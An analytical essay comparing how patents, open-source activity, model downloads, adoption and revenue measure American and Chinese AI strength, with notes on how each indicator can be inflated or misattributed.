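China received 69.7% of the world's AI patent grants in 2023 and 74.2% in 2024. Some reports on the 2026 AI Index give the lower figure, but it comes from Stanford HAI's 2025 edition. China's 2024 share amounts to 97,990 patents, compared with 15,920 for the United States. (The text of the 2026 edition gives the American number as 15,290, apparently with two digits swapped, because only 15,920 matches the published share of 12.1%.)

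Stanford HAI counts AI patents using the European Patent Office's worldwide database, grouping all filings for the same invention. It identifies AI patents by keywords in translated titles and abstracts and by official classification codes. It credits each invention to the country whose patent office granted it first, which may not be where the inventor works. If a South Korean company applies in both Seoul and Beijing and Beijing grants the patent first, China gets the credit, so a faster patent office raises its country's share.

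#### Why domestic patents inflate easily

An applicant who files only at home has to satisfy a single patent office. China is said to grant patents on algorithms more readily than the United States or Europe, and many of them would probably fail if challenged in court, according to IP CloseUp's *China has Tripled U.S. A.I. Patent Output* (2024). The Indian paper mill that sells places on conference papers also offers places on patents.

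Suppose a granted patent is worth $3,000 to an applicant in bonuses and career benefits. It costs $1,500 to obtain at home and $15,000 in each foreign country, including translation and local lawyers. A domestic patent then pays for itself even if the invention is worthless, while a foreign one is worth filing only if the applicant expects to earn more than $15,000 from it abroad. The foreign application must also satisfy a second examiner with different standards.

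Fewer than 10% of China's patent applications on generative AI are filed abroad, according to MUFG. If the same share applied to all 97,990 of its AI patent grants from 2024, fewer than 9,800 would have foreign counterparts. The United States would match that number if 62% of its own AI patents had foreign counterparts. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate for generative AI applications to grants across all of AI. But it suggests that most of China's sixfold lead would disappear if only patents with foreign counterparts were counted.

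Counting foreign filings has its own bias, in favor of small countries. A Swiss company has to file abroad because its home market is small, whereas an American or Chinese company may be content with protection at home. The measure therefore works better for comparing two large countries than for comparing a large one with a small one.

#### Citations from later patents

American patents received 51.9% of the citations that later patents made to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. Comparing 51.9% with the American share of grants, 12.1%, would overstate the influence of each American patent, because the two figures cover different periods. The citations accumulated over 15 years, and the United States received 42.8% of grants in 2015.

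A better comparison is the share of patents that are never cited. Adjusting for patent age, Stanford HAI estimates that 19% of American AI patents remain uncited, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. Some of the gap may reflect citation habits, since countries differ in how much their patents cite, and inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) also finds that China leads in patent counts and the United States in citation impact, with Europe marginal in both.

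#### AI-drafted patents

A language model can draft a patent claim as easily as an abstract, so patents should be open to the same inflation as papers. Stanford HAI's count doesn't separate AI-drafted patents from others, and it shows no surge in grants, whose growth slowed from 29.6% in 2023 to 8.2% in 2024. But a patent office can take years to examine an application, so many of the 2024 grants must come from applications written before chatbots could draft them well. An analyst looking for AI-drafted patents would do better to start with recent applications, especially those filed in only one country, and could use the vocabulary methods that work on papers.

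### Open software and models

China's share of open AI development is anywhere between 11% and 73%, depending on the measure.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub AI projects with at least 10 stars, 2025 | 11.0% | 31.7% |
| All stars given to such projects | 12.9% | 43.0% |
| Hugging Face downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face downloads of leading language models, to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
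| Text processed by leading open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% | At most 27.3% |

#### Locating a programmer

GitHub hosts about 5.6 million AI projects. Most are personal experiments that nobody else uses, so Stanford HAI calculates national shares from the 3.7% with at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like. Stars are easy to give, so the filter removes abandoned projects better than it would stop a deliberate campaign to inflate the count.

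Stanford HAI assigns GitHub projects to countries by the owner's internet address. This fails for China, where many developers reach GitHub through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer elsewhere and can make a programmer in Shanghai appear to be in Los Angeles. The 2026 edition therefore uses the location listed in users' profiles for mainland China and Hong Kong, and internet addresses for every other country.

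Suppose developers in China own 150 of 1,000 projects and developers in the United States own 300. If 40% of the Chinese projects belong to people who connect through American VPNs, counting by internet address gives the United States 360 projects and China 90, or 9% instead of 15%. If the owners of 80% of the Chinese projects state their location truthfully, counting by profile gives China 120 projects, or 12%. Profiles can also overcount China, since a student who moves from Beijing to Boston may never update hers.

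Neither method counts developers who use Chinese sites such as Gitee and GitCode, so China's 11.0% is probably too low. A change of method between editions of the AI Index can also look like a change in activity, so China's GitHub share can't be reliably compared across editions.

#### What a download measures

Hugging Face is the main site for sharing AI models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses cleaner download data than the public counts, obtained with the help of the site's staff. It counts one download per user per day and drops models with fewer than 200 downloads. For national shares, it includes a download only if the model was less than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

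Chinese developers passed American ones on this measure, but 57.6% of the downloads aren't assigned to any country. They went to models from unaffiliated users or international online groups, some of which only repackage other developers' models. For example, downloads of a repackaged version of Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, count towards the group that repackaged it. China leads by 1.3 percentage points, so the United States would overtake it if assigning those downloads to countries added over 1.3 points more to the American share than to the Chinese share. China's lead is as fragile as India's lead over the United States in papers, for a similar reason.

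Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, find a much larger gap. They follow about 1,500 prominent language models and assign each to the country where its developer is headquartered. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American ones 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Without them, China would have about 208 million, less than a third of the American total.

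Those downloads are also a poor measure of frontier capability. About three quarters are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Alibaba leads partly because it releases many small, convenient models. Downloads undercount the use of large models, because a company can download one once and then serve millions of customers from its own copy.

Lambert and Brand also use data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Chinese models' share of the text processed by leading open models on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as unreliable because its selection of models and its users are limited and it favours models that are hard to reach elsewhere. The exact share therefore seems unsafe to rely on, but the shift is probably real because it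 matches the direction of the download data.

#### Faking downloads

In May 2026, a malicious copy of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face recorded more than 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the security researchers who found it thought the numbers "were almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the copy look legitimate.

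Faking downloads is therefore easy enough for criminals to do it incidentally. Closing the gap of 427 million downloads between Chinese and American models would take about 1,750 such campaigns, which somebody would probably notice. The risk of distortion is greater for a country with few downloads, or for a ranking of individual models. Counting only one download per user per day stops a single computer from inflating the figures, but not a network of thousands.

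Software testing can unintentionally inflate a country's model download count. Whenever programmers test vLLM, a popular tool for running models, the software automatically downloads a small model that Meta released in 2022, which adds to the American total.

### Adoption and revenue

Adoption measures show how much a country uses AI, including AI invented elsewhere, so they can show strengths that measures of invention don't. China and Europe had the fastest growth in companies' use of generative AI in 2025, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* (2026), a newsletter's account of the AI Index. Europe made only two notable models that year. India doesn't appear in Stanford HAI's chart of notable models, but ThePrint (2026) reports that it ranks first in the world on LinkedIn's index of AI skills, with a score of 3.0.

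AI adoption can grow faster in a country that uses AI less. A rise from 20% to 30% of companies is proportionally larger than a rise from 60% to 70%, but it still leaves adoption less than half as high. Survey results also depend on what managers call AI. LinkedIn members list their own skills, and adding "prompt engineering" to a profile is easier than writing a paper.

Industrial robot installations, a physical measure of adoption, are harder to inflate because factory managers have little reason to buy robots for the sake of a statistic. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, up from 51.1% in 2023, while installations fell in the United States and Germany. However, many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no AI, and China would install a lot of them regardless of its strength in AI because it has the world's largest manufacturing sector.

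If a Brazilian company pays an American one $1 million for AI services, the purchase counts toward Brazil's adoption and the United States' revenue. Download figures leave out closed models, which users can reach only through their developers. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which closed models accounted for 80% of use and 95% of revenue. If Chinese companies had 70% of both the use and the revenue of open models, and none of either for closed models, they would have 14% of all use and 3.5% of all revenue.

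Auditors check company accounts, so revenue is harder to fake than downloads. But private companies often disclose little, and revenue can understate the effect of a low-priced product. For example, a free open model earns its developer nothing even if a million small businesses rely on it.

American companies attracted $285.9 billion in private AI investment in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion that Chinese companies attracted. This comparison leaves out Chinese government funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

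### How the indicators compare

| Indicator | Tracks AI ability? | Cost of inflating it | Credit to the right country | Complete and current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication count | Weakly | Very low | Good where affiliations exist | Many affiliations missing; a year or more late |
| Citations and high-impact papers | Somewhat | Low | Same as papers; home bias | Later than papers |
| Leading conference papers | Somewhat | Moderate | Same as papers | Current; omits companies' secret work |
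| Notable models | Well | Moderate | Unclear for multinationals | Selective; revised often |
| Model performance | Very well | Moderate | Good, except for distillation | Current; omits unreleased models |
| Computing power | Well | Very high to build, low to overstate | Depends on location, owner or user | Estimates only |
| Researchers | Fairly well | Low | Errors in profiles and affiliations | China often missing; recent moves late |
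| Patent grants | Weakly | Low | Goes to the first office to grant | Years late |
| Patents filed abroad | Somewhat | High | Favours small countries | Years late |
| GitHub projects and downloads | Somewhat | Low | Poor | Current; omits Chinese sites |
| Business adoption | Use, not invention | Low in surveys | Good | Few comparable surveys |
| Revenue | Commercial strength | High | Goes to the seller | Private companies missing |

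Even the better indicators change when the data are updated. The web version of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives 59 notable models for the United States and 35 for China in 2025, while the full chapter gives 50 and 30. The ratio between the two countries is nearly the same in both versions, so it is safer to quote than the totals.

Averaging several indicators helps only if their errors are different. Suppose each indicator misses a country's true position by a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of *n* indicators is

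σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If four indicators each have a typical error of 10 points and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of 5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 9.2 points, barely better than a single indicator. Averaging just two indicators with unrelated errors would be more accurate, with a typical error of 7.1 points.

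Publication counts, citations, high-impact papers and counts of conference authors all depend on records of papers. A missing affiliation or a surge in agent-written manuscripts can affect several of them at once, so when they agree, they only weakly confirm one another. Counts of papers on a particular topic have the same problem and can change sharply from year to year. The United States had 788 papers on responsible AI at major conferences in 2024, against China's 322. In 2025, according to CIW, China had 812 and the United States 394. Adding such a count to an index that already includes papers and citations mostly gives papers more weight.

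Measures of computing power, model performance and business adoption have different sources of error from publication counts. Paper mills inflate publication counts but don't add computing power, and a company that trains its model on a benchmark's questions raises the model's score without changing how many factories use AI. An analyst who already has a publication count therefore learns more from one estimate of computing power than from three more measures based on papers. The errors aren't fully independent, though. People tend to download the models that score best, so an inflated benchmark score may also raise a model's downloads.
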